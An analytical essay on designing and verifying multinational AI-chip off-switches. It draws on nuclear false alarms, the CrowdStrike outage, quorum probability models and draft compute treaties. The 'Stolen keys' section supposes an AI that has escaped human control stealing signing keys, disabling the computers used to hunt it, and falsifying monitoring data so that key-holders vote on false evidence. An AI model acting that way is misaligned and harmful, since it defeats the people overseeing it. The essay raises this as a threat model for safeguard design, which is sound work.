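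In June 1980, a NORAD computer sent out false reports of missile launches even though NORAD's sensors were working. The computer regularly sent other commands a message that normally reported "000" launches. A fault changed some zeros to twos, so the message reported 2 launches and then 200, and American bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again.

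Evidence from other parts of the warning system ended the alarms in both years. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) judges that the most important function of America's warning satellites until then had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles. A compute treaty would need a comparable source of evidence that could show a suspected training run was not happening.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he doubted the new satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

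Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the alarm had probably already gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff's officers had believed the alarm, the most that could have followed was a "preliminary command", which only made it possible to send such an order. The leaders would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

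The Soviet Union could delay its response to an alarm because it expected enough missiles to survive an attack. Its operators also had good reasons to doubt an alarm, because they knew the equipment was unreliable and expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. Neither reason would apply much to an alarm about compute. A state could start a secret training run without a preceding crisis, and a treaty organisation would want governments to believe that its sensors were reliable.

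American safeguards might have worked less well in other circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Officials would probably have been more suspicious then, and the earlier arithmetic shows how a more suspicious official can take the same alarm as near-certain proof of an attack.

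People can also stop a mistaken command. In the mid-1970s, the command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert because of a technical fault. Podvig reports that staff at all but one of about thirty centres recognised the mistake and did not obey. A fully automatic system would lack this protection, because a chip with an off-switch would carry out any command with a valid signature.

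### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a routine software update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, accidentally crashed computers around the world. The company's software runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent instructions about new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, only 78 minutes later.

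The underlying mistake dated from February, when a new type of instruction specified 21 inputs but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Until July, instructions of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. One of the July instructions required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

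CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such instructions, but it was also designed to expect 21 inputs. It therefore missed the error, as a second sensor would if it had the same fault as the first. Earlier tests had also missed the problem, and the company trusted the checker partly because those tests had succeeded. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to small groups of computers first.

The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but screens at Gatwick Airport in Britain were soon warning of possible travel delays. Withdrawing the update did not revive computers that had already crashed. Staff had to apply the recommended fix to each one by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million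 devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

An agreed off-switch would have a similar structure, with one trusted sender and many machines that accept its messages. Checking signatures would not have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, because the faulty update came from CrowdStrike itself. AI chips are less varied than office computers, so one error might stop a larger share of them, but they sit in far fewer buildings, where engineers could start repairs at once. A treaty organisation would at least need to test each command on a few chips before sending it to the rest, and keep a way to restart chips that no longer respond to messages.

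### Stolen keys

Someone who stole the right keys could trigger an off-switch even if it had no technical fault. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages, and in which researchers found flaws that could have allowed tampering. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, and one failed design does not prove that every design would fail. But its warning about single points of failure does apply to a switch with one master key.

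Engineers can avoid having a single master key by giving each holder a share of the signing key. With a quorum of three, any three holders can produce a valid signature together without ever assembling the complete key in one place. A thief would have to break into three separate organisations. This protection would fail if all the holders kept their shares in the same model of vault and that model had a flaw.

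Criminals might steal the keys to demand a ransom. A government might steal them before an invasion, so that the shutdown would appear to come from the treaty organisation. An AI system that had escaped human control might use them to shut down the computers that people were using to search for it. If chips needed permission to run, it might steal the signing keys to authorise its own chips.

No such system exists, so no AI has stolen its keys. A capable AI could, however, attack every key holder at once, so the holders could not count on their failures being independent. It might instead falsify the monitoring data. The holders would then vote in good faith to shut down a project that had done nothing wrong, and a quorum would offer little protection because they would all have seen the same false evidence.

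### When the leader is the problem

Reliable sensors and secure keys do not help if the person entitled to give the order is reckless. Nuclear powers have faced this problem for decades. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) states that senior officers may advise the president but must transmit and carry out the order. The service's *Defense Primer* (2020) adds that the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress.

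The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that this arrangement, known as sole authority, rests largely on policy tradition. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. Sole authority keeps the decision with an elected civilian and allows a very quick response. During the 1979 alarm, Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

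American forces also use safeguards to prevent the launch of a nuclear weapon without permission. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must act together, so a disturbed or disloyal officer cannot use a weapon alone. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code. They protect against thieves, terrorists and soldiers who have the weapon but no authority to use it.

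Neither safeguard stops a foolish order from a president, because both establish only that an order is genuine. The two officers turn their keys together because the rule requires it, and the lock opens because the right person has released the code. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

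Officers should refuse a plainly illegal order, but a reckless order may be legal. Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks. During Richard Nixon's last days as president in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear authority to do so, and a state deciding whether to let a foreign leader have the ability to disable its computing could hardly rely on an official stepping in like this.

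Locks can also lose their value when an organisation fears delay more than misuse. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force long kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied it.

The Soviet Union divided the launch decision among several people. Podvig believes that a conference call would have had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Such a group can restrain one reckless member, but is less likely to do so if the leader has chosen the others for their loyalty or can dismiss them during the call.

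### A switch that three states in ten could use

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would spread the decision across many governments. It builds on the MAIM regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored facilities and supervise AI development there.

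The organisation could punish a member's violation by restricting its access to advanced models and, in the most serious cases, to computing in general. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members. Member states would also hold off-switches that work without the organisation's consent. Activating them would take about 30% of members, though this figure is only an illustration and the threshold might be higher, possibly above half.

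The author wants a low threshold mainly because a dangerous project may have powerful allies. If a shutdown needed a majority, a large alliance could protect its project by withholding its votes. A 30% threshold also gives smaller states some real power, but should still prevent one state or a handful of states from misusing the switch. The states hold the switch independently so that they can act even if someone takes control of the organisation.

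MSADS has a last resort that needs no vote. In extreme cases, a state with the means could fire missiles at the facilities, which would be in remote places. The author sees this as the ultimate check on a captured organisation. But it does not solve the problem of sole authority, because a reckless leader who failed to gather enough votes could claim that the case was extreme and attack anyway.

### How many keys a shutdown should need

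A simple model shows why a threshold near 30% is attractive. Suppose that ten states hold keys. In any year, each has a 5% chance of backing an unjustified shutdown. When a shutdown is justified, each has a 70% chance of backing it. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least *q* of them vote for a shutdown is

Σ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = *q* to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* states from ten, and *p* is 0.05 for abuse and 0.7 for justified action. The table also shows what happens if three of the ten always vote together, with the same 5% and 70% chances for the three as a bloc.

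| Votes needed | Abuse in a year, all independent | Justified action, all independent | Abuse in a year, with a bloc of three | Justified action, with a bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% | 34% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.6% | Over 99.9% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99.8% | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.5% | 96.2% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 85.0% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

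If any one state can order a shutdown alone, abuse is likely within two years. Requiring three votes cuts the yearly chance of abuse to 1.2% and hardly affects justified shutdowns. Requiring six almost eliminates abuse, but about one justified shutdown in seven would fail. At 1.2% a year, the chance of abuse over twenty years is about 21%, so a treaty meant to last might do better with a quorum of four.

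If three states vote as a bloc, abuse becomes more than four times as likely under a quorum of three, because one decision supplies all the votes. The members would need a quorum of four to bring the risk back to about its former level. They should therefore count independent decisions rather than states, which is difficult when alliances change and governments conceal how much influence they have over one another.

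The model also supports the MSADS argument about powerful friends. If the accused state and two allies refuse every shutdown, seven possible votes remain. A justified shutdown would then go ahead 97% of the time with a quorum of three, but only 33% with a quorum of six.

More members would help if they were independent. In a group of thirty with a quorum of nine, the yearly chance of abuse would be about one in 90,000. If nine of those states followed a single leader, the chance would return to about 5%. The same would happen if nine governments believed the same false intelligence report.

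States could also divide control of each key at home. Suppose using a key requires approval from both the national leader and a second official, who would refuse 80% of unjustified requests but only 10% of justified ones. Each state's chance of backing abuse would fall from 5% to 1%, and its chance of backing a justified shutdown from 70% to 63%. With ten independent states and a quorum of three, the chance of abuse would fall from 1.2% to about 0.01% a year, while the chance of a justified shutdown being approved would fall only from 99.8% to 99.3%. These benefits depend on the leader being unable to simply replace the second official.

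All these percentages come from invented inputs. The model counts any three abusive votes in the same year as one successful plot, even if the states wanted to shut down different targets. It also leaves out a good deal, including persuasion and bribery, which would make votes less independent. The comparison between quorums is more reliable than any single figure.

In a design that relies on expiring licences, holders stop the chips by withholding signatures instead of giving them. To let any three of ten holders stop the chips, the system must require eight signatures for each renewal. Three holders who were offline would then have the same effect as three who objected. If each holder missed a daily renewal 1% of the time, at least three would miss the same one about once in 24 years. Storing spare permission on the chips would keep them running through a short absence.

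### Why two states cannot solve the problem alone

The United States and China might prefer an agreement between themselves, but a switch with two holders can only require one key or both. If one key is enough, either state can abuse the switch, and with the same 5% yearly chance for each, the combined risk is nearly 10% a year. If both keys are necessary, abuse almost disappears, but the switch serves almost no purpose because the accused state can veto its own shutdown.

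The United States and China could try to deter misuse by building a switch that stopped both countries' compute whenever either used its key. A state that wanted to damage its rival would then have to damage itself too. But the United States has far more AI compute than China, so the loss would be unequal. A state that was falling behind, or that had hidden compute, might still gain from using the switch. A leader who did not care about the damage at home would not be deterred.

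Adding a neutral key-holder breaks the deadlock by allowing two of the three key-holders to authorize a shutdown. The accused will refuse, so the accuser must persuade the neutral. With the earlier probabilities, the yearly risk of abuse falls to about 0.5%, but a justified shutdown goes ahead only 49% of the time because both the accuser and the neutral must agree. If the accuser needed the support of only one member of a panel of three neutrals, a justified shutdown would go ahead 68% of the time, and the yearly risk of abuse would be about 1.4%.

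Each superpower would press neutral holders for support, and a small country that buys its chips or weapons from one side may find it hard to refuse. The holders would also need experts who could judge the evidence, and vaults that could withstand the best hackers in the world. If they relied on one superpower's intelligence, their vote would not be an independent check against error.

### Slower, smaller and temporary shutdowns

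A delay between the vote and the shutdown gives people time to find a mistake. The Soviet preliminary command is a useful model. An early vote could prepare the switch, and a later one could activate it after investigators had examined the evidence. In the example with one sensor, investigators who exposed nine out of ten false alarms would raise the share of real alarms among those left from 9% to about 50%. A delay would also give colleagues time to restrain a reckless leader.

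But a real violator could also use the delay to copy a model's weights, move them to undeclared machines or hurry to finish the training run. A two-day delay would matter far more if the dangerous work needed another week than if it needed another year. A rival that thought two days was too long might resort to sabotage instead of waiting.

Another option is to stop only some of the chips. The holders could begin with a small group, as software companies do with updates, and halt if hospitals or banks reported trouble. However, a small cut would barely slow a violator. If its work could be spread evenly over the remaining chips, losing 10% of them would turn a ten-day job into one of about eleven days. Losing 90% would turn it into a hundred-day job, which might allow time for an investigation and leave some capacity for essential services. But the violator would choose which work to keep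 running, and might not choose the hospitals'.

Automatic restoration would limit how long a mistaken or malicious shutdown could last. For example, the chips could restart after three days unless the holders voted again. A leader who had tricked or bullied others into voting for a shutdown would have to do so again each time to extend it. But a violator might only have to wait for the coalition to lose interest, and three days could be long enough to cover an invasion. The chips would also have to restart without a new message from the holders, or a broken communication link could prolong the outage. That requires a timer inside each chip or facility, which the owner might try to alter.

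The holders could require fewer votes to start a temporary shutdown than to extend it. For example, three votes out of ten might stop compute for three days, while an extension would need six. In the model with independent states, the yearly chance of an unjustified three-day shutdown would be 1.2%, and the chance of an unjustified extension would be close to zero. A justified shutdown would almost always begin, but the holders would extend it only 85% of the time. States that feared a runaway AI more than a three-day outage would probably want the lower quorum for extensions as well.

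## What each side would have to verify

A quorum or time limit protects a state only if the switch enforces it, and neither the United States nor China would accept the other's assurance that it does. Before accepting an off-switch, each would want to know whether it reaches all of the rival's compute, whether it works, and whether anyone could use it outside the agreed conditions. In a dispute, they would also have to establish whether the alleged violation happened and, after a shutdown, who triggered it.

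### Does the switch reach every chip?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would apply to any "covered chip cluster", a group of AI chips in one place or on one network with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

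Groups of 16 or fewer H100 chips could remain unmonitored. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

A dishonest government might report that some chips had burned out and then run them in secret. The MIRI draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its clusters or permanently disable them. The draft acknowledges that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses its drafters found in earlier treaties. A government that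 had decided to leave would have little reason to comply, so the clause would depend on the threat of force.

A register covers only the chips that governments declare. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into preventing the misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two tasks are manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a declared building if all else fails, and new chips come from a narrow supply chain in which one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the necessary memory. Finding hidden chips that already exist is the hardest task, and it gets harder as the site gets smaller.

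Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite pictures. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The table lists these descriptions with the time each cluster would need to break a training limit, scaled from the figures in the MIRI draft.

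| Hidden H100s | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large site with heavy power lines | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling plant for its size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Shipping container | 4 months | 320 years |

Under the MIRI limit, a cluster too small to be noticed in satellite images could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with limits as high as 10²⁷ operations, which the same cluster would need more than a generation to reach. A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it permits more capable models.

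The estimate that satellites can find sites of 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also help to find large sites, since few customers draw 10 megawatts day and night, but they are less useful for finding a container of 100 chips, because millions of businesses use as much power.

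Those figures assume no deliberate concealment. With it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner, and by the paper's estimate, further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A state might also put chips under the sea, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training.

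Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another country could watch it and search departing vehicles. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, so they could help check a tip but not search thousands of ordinary buildings. The treaty's executive council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide.

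Tips would come mostly from the electricians, cooling engineers and researchers that a secret data centre needs. Both drafts would oblige governments to offer asylum to anyone who reported such a site. That would help more in some countries than in others, because an engineer at a closed military site may have no safe way to make contact.

### What five hidden units are worth

Suppose two states each own 100 units of compute. The first declares all of it, and the second declares 95 units and hides 5. Hiding them gains the second state almost nothing at first, since it has 100 units either way. But if a shutdown stops all declared compute on both sides, the second state still has 5 working units while the first has none.

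The cheat's advantage depends on how much declared compute keeps running.

| Declared compute still running | State hiding 5 units | Honest state | Cheat's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | None |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | 14.5 | 10 | 45% |
| 1% | 5.95 | 1 | Nearly sixfold |
| 0% | 5 | 0 | Honest state has nothing |

Each hidden chip becomes more valuable as a shutdown stops more of the declared chips. A state with a hidden reserve might therefore provoke a mutual shutdown on purpose. Leaving a tenth of declared compute running under inspection would reduce the advantage of hiding chips, but it would also leave a violator with more usable compute.

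Five hidden units would need 20 months to do what 100 could do in one, so they would give the government that hid them little advantage in a brief shutdown but a great deal in one lasting several years. If each government expects the other to hide some chips, both will. Neither would then have an advantage, but both could continue dangerous projects at a twentieth of the speed.

Five per cent is realistic, since a million missing chips would be about a twentieth of the 20.2 million. Nobody knows how many of the missing chips are hidden and how many belong to small firms that researchers have not traced, but they do not all belong to one state.

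### Does it work when someone uses it?

The key-holders could test a reversible switch by choosing chips at random, ordering them to stop, and watching the power meters. If the owner had disabled the switch in 1% of the chips, a test of 300 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. That probability hardly depends on how many chips the data centre has. But in a country with a million chips, 1% is 10,000, enough to complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. To be equally confident of catching tampering with 0.1% of the chips, the key-holders would have to test about 3,000.

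A successful test also shows only that the switch worked that day. Between tests, each side would need cameras and seals to check that nobody had opened the machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Testing a switch that destroys chips is even harder, because every test destroys some of them.

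The MIRI draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based controls able to resist a competent state that feared getting caught. Until then, its plan relies on inspectors with continuous access to the machines. Where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Inspectors can easily confirm this because a running chip uses power and gives off heat.

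### Whose chip is it?

The owner of a data centre would fear that a chip designed by the rival contained a secret way to shut down the centre or copy its data, while the rival would fear that a chip designed by the owner would ignore a genuine command. Inspecting the chip would not resolve either fear. An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors, and researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few of them, without altering the visible layout.

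The switch could be moved into a small separate chip that engineers from both countries design together. The chip could be simple enough for both to check completely, and its technology old enough for factories in either country to make. But an intelligence agency that noticed a flaw during the joint review would have a strong reason to hide it. The owner might also wire the main processor to bypass the small chip, so inspectors would have to examine the whole circuit board.

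The two sides could guard against a dishonest factory by ordering more chips than they need and letting each side take a random sample home to dissect. By the same arithmetic as for testing the switch, dissecting 300 would probably expose an alteration present in 1% of the chips, if the alteration is visible under a microscope. Sampling does not protect against a flaw in the shared design, because every chip would have it and none would look unusual.

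A third approach is to monitor the rival's chips from outside, without modifying them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifying state record a timestamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from data; it changes if the data changes, but does not reveal what the data contains. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. The verifier could use its own computers, and glass splitters, which contain no electronics, could copy the light signals in the cables.

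External monitoring works best for a model that answers users, because each piece of work has a clear beginning and end. Training can run for weeks inside the building with little traffic in or out, so monitors have less to compare. The method also does not help find undeclared compute, which the paper places outside its scope, and it cannot stop a violation.

The simplest controls may be the easiest to trust. Both sides can understand a circuit breaker on a building's power supply, though it cuts all power only if the backup generators are wired in behind it. Inspectors can also see whether slow cables connect the chips. The MIRI draft notes that, with 2025 methods, chips with slow connections can run a finished model but not train a large one. These controls are blunt, since a breaker stops a hospital's computing along with everything else in the building.

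### Can anyone use it outside the agreed conditions?

One successful test is evidence that a switch works, but to show that nobody can misuse it, engineers would have to rule out every other way of triggering it. They could send commands with too few signatures, an expired date or the wrong target, and check that the chips kept running. These tests would catch careless mistakes but not a secret command known only to the designer, because nobody else would know what to send.

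The owner could partly protect itself by placing a filter of its own design in front of the switch, which would pass on only commands signed by the full quorum. The rival would then worry that the filter might block a genuine order. The holders would test for this with unannounced drills, sending valid commands to a few chips. Each side would rely on its own equipment to guard against the danger it feared most, and on testing for the rest.

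Even if the equipment works as declared, loose rules could still allow misuse. The MIRI draft allows remote deactivation as a verification method, and the executive council could disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", without proof of a violation. The draft also mentions, but does not adopt, "mutual killswitches" with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Either country could use its killswitch without a quorum's approval, and the damage could not be undone if the other country were later found innocent.

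Neither side can verify the other's latent cyber capabilities. A country can test a missile in full view without helping its rival to stop the next one. But if American hackers proved they had access to a Chinese training centre by switching off a row of machines, Chinese engineers would look for the weakness and fix it. If the hackers stayed hidden, China might reasonably doubt that they could do anything. A government can point to past operations such as Stuxnet, but these are poor evidence of what it can reach today.

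A state cannot prove that it lacks such access either. It might promise to stay out of hospitals and nuclear warning systems, but no inspector could count the copies of a program or confirm that all of them had been deleted. The supply of usable weaknesses may also shrink. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend itself. A state cannot easily rely on a deterrent that becomes less effective with each use, and it may be tempted to attack while the deterrent still works.

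Barnett and Scher's requirement that laboratories keep thieves out but let a rival government in creates a further conflict, because an ordinary software flaw that lets the rival in could also let thieves in. Among their open questions, they ask what a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres would be.

Theft and sabotage, however, have partly different requirements. A thief has to copy a very large file out of the building, while a saboteur only has to interrupt the work. A laboratory could therefore protect its model by severely restricting outgoing data, yet leave its power and cooling exposed to a rival. But terrorists could attack the cooling too, and the rival would have only its crudest methods left. An agreed off-switch better reconciles security with the rival's ability to stop the work, because the rival's access depends on a key and the laboratory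 can repair every flaw it finds.

### Did the alleged violation happen?

Inspectors would have plenty of evidence at a declared site. The MIRI draft requires developers to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, and to include the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Afterwards they could rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. A match would show that the chips could have done what the operator said. If the site had used much more power than the declared work needed, it was probably running something else as well.

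Reruns may not match the original exactly, because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the parties would have to agree in advance how close a match must be. Military data centres are a bigger gap. The draft treaty allows less physical access to sensitive sites, which makes it easier to accept but gives a party that wants to cheat an obvious place to do so. Checking how people use a finished model is also much harder than checking whether they are training a new one.

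Verification could also be too slow. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 28 hours. Investigators might prove the violation only after the model existed, and the remedy would then be to find and delete copies of the model.

Nuclear inspectors could sometimes settle a dispute with one measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can similarly measure whether an AI system will do harm. The MIRI drafters would prefer to limit what models can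 do, but they count training operations because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

The need for verification limits the promises that states can usefully make. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses assurances that one state's AI work will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent or upset the balance of power. Governments want these assurances most. But although inspectors can count computing operations, deciding whether AI work threatens a deterrent requires judgement, and the two governments would probably disagree.

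### Is AI progress too hard to observe?

Without a treaty, a government would have to judge a rival's progress from satellites and spies. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such evidence is too unreliable for MAIM. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design and fail to act.

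He gives four reasons. First, governments watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Second, a breakthrough may come too fast for anyone to confirm it and respond. Third, the work takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Fourth, spying on a project also lets a government steal from it, so the rival will resist with secrecy and false information. A state that feared a sudden breakthrough might then attack on weak evidence because waiting seemed worse.

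Barnett and Scher had suggested an answer three months earlier, which was for states to increase visibility. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, for example, countries let one another fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. Governments could agree early not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They could also dismantle some of their data centres, so that a rush to build superintelligence would take longer and rivals would have more time to notice it.

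These measures answer Arnold well on hardware but do much less about algorithms. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Instead of a building with conspicuous cooling equipment, it would then need a space not much bigger than a shipping container. The draft therefore proposes restricting research as well, and having American and Chinese officials interview researchers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but concedes that a handful of people with a new approach could escape notice.

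Verification also changes the nature of MAIM, which was attractive because rivals could restrain each other without trust or negotiation. A regime with inspection flights, bans on bunkers and dismantled data centres requires a good deal of both, and Barnett and Scher say it would resemble their off-switch. Arnold thinks deterrence through MAIM could still work if governments tracked algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips, and agreed on clear thresholds for action.

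### Who triggered the shutdown?

The signature on a stop command identifies a key, but if several holders share that key, it may not show which of them signed. In many schemes that let any three of ten holders sign together, the finished signature looks the same whichever three took part. That secrecy protects small states from reprisals, but also protects anyone who misuses the command. A treaty could require each holder to sign a separate record of its vote, with copies kept in several countries so that nobody could alter the record undetected.

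These records would also expose a government that stopped its own chips and blamed a rival, perhaps to justify an attack. If no copy of the record contained a valid command, investigators would look for a fault, a theft of keys or a fraud. But the records could not prove who had used a key, since a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as the owner's.

Expiring permission is harder to investigate, because a missing message leaves no signature. The holders could agree to send a signed "yes" or "no" at every renewal, so that silence would normally mean a breakdown. A hostile holder could still pretend that its equipment had failed, but that excuse would be harder to sustain if any holder that fell silent had to admit engineers from the other states within a day.

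For sabotage and military force, the MIRI draft relies on states to report their own actions. A state that took "protective action" would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the executive council would review whether the action was justified. But the state could delay this statement until "security permits", and a state that had abused the right would have a strong reason to stay silent. Investigators would then need access to the broken machines, which may hold the victim's most valuable secrets. The victim may therefore rather leave its accusation unproven than allow an open inquiry.

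### When the inspectors' list becomes a target list

A list of sites to inspect can also be used as a list of targets. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive everything the treaty's technical body received, including the register, without filtering. Inspectors would also learn where power enters a building and how its cooling works. The draft treats some of this exposure as useful for enforcing the treaty, but it would be just as useful to a government planning a surprise attack.

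The register would add little for the largest data centres, because satellites and company announcements already reveal their locations. It would add most for small and military sites. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would require less sharing than its sister draft. Under it, governments would send their registers to an international agency, which would disclose information about declared training runs only if it found a violation.

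Nuclear powers have accepted similar exposure. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear forces in a classified agreement. Each could accept the risk because it also had submarines at sea, which a list of coordinates would not help the other to find. Data centres are more vulnerable than those submarines because they cannot move and few could withstand a missile.

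A closer parallel is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, despite fighting each other in 1999. Members of a compute treaty could likewise promise not to attack the sites on its register, except in shutdowns that the members had approved. The promise would not stop a determined attacker, but the attacker could not claim that it hadn't known what it was hitting.

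Cryptography could keep most addresses secret. Each state would write down the address of every declared site, add a random number to each, and publish only the hashes. It could not change the list afterwards, and its rival could not read it. If the rival suspected a particular building, the state would reveal the matching entry to show it had declared the site. If it had no such entry, the rival would have grounds for a challenge inspection. Inspectors could also pick hashes at random and ask to visit those sites. In a country with 400 sites, 20 random visits a year would reveal 5% of the addresses. The treaty would also have to limit questions about particular buildings, or a rival could map the whole list by asking about one after another.

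Secrecy of this kind does not protect a site once someone has found it, so a state that feared a first strike would still want some compute in reserve. If it kept the reserve secret, its rival could not distinguish the reserve from cheating. Inspectors might instead count and seal an agreed number of spare chips, which the owner would store, switched off, wherever it chose. A surprise attack would achieve less, but the owner could break the seals after a mutual shutdown and have its five hidden units after all. Equal reserves would remove this advantage over the rival, but both states could still slowly restart a dangerous project.

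## Why states accept or refuse such arrangements

A government might refuse an off-switch even if inspectors could check every chip and every signature, because it expected to be worse off with one. An agreed switch lowers the risk from a rival's AI but also gives the rival a new way to do harm. Whether a government considers the bargain worthwhile depends heavily on how much it distrusts the other key-holders.

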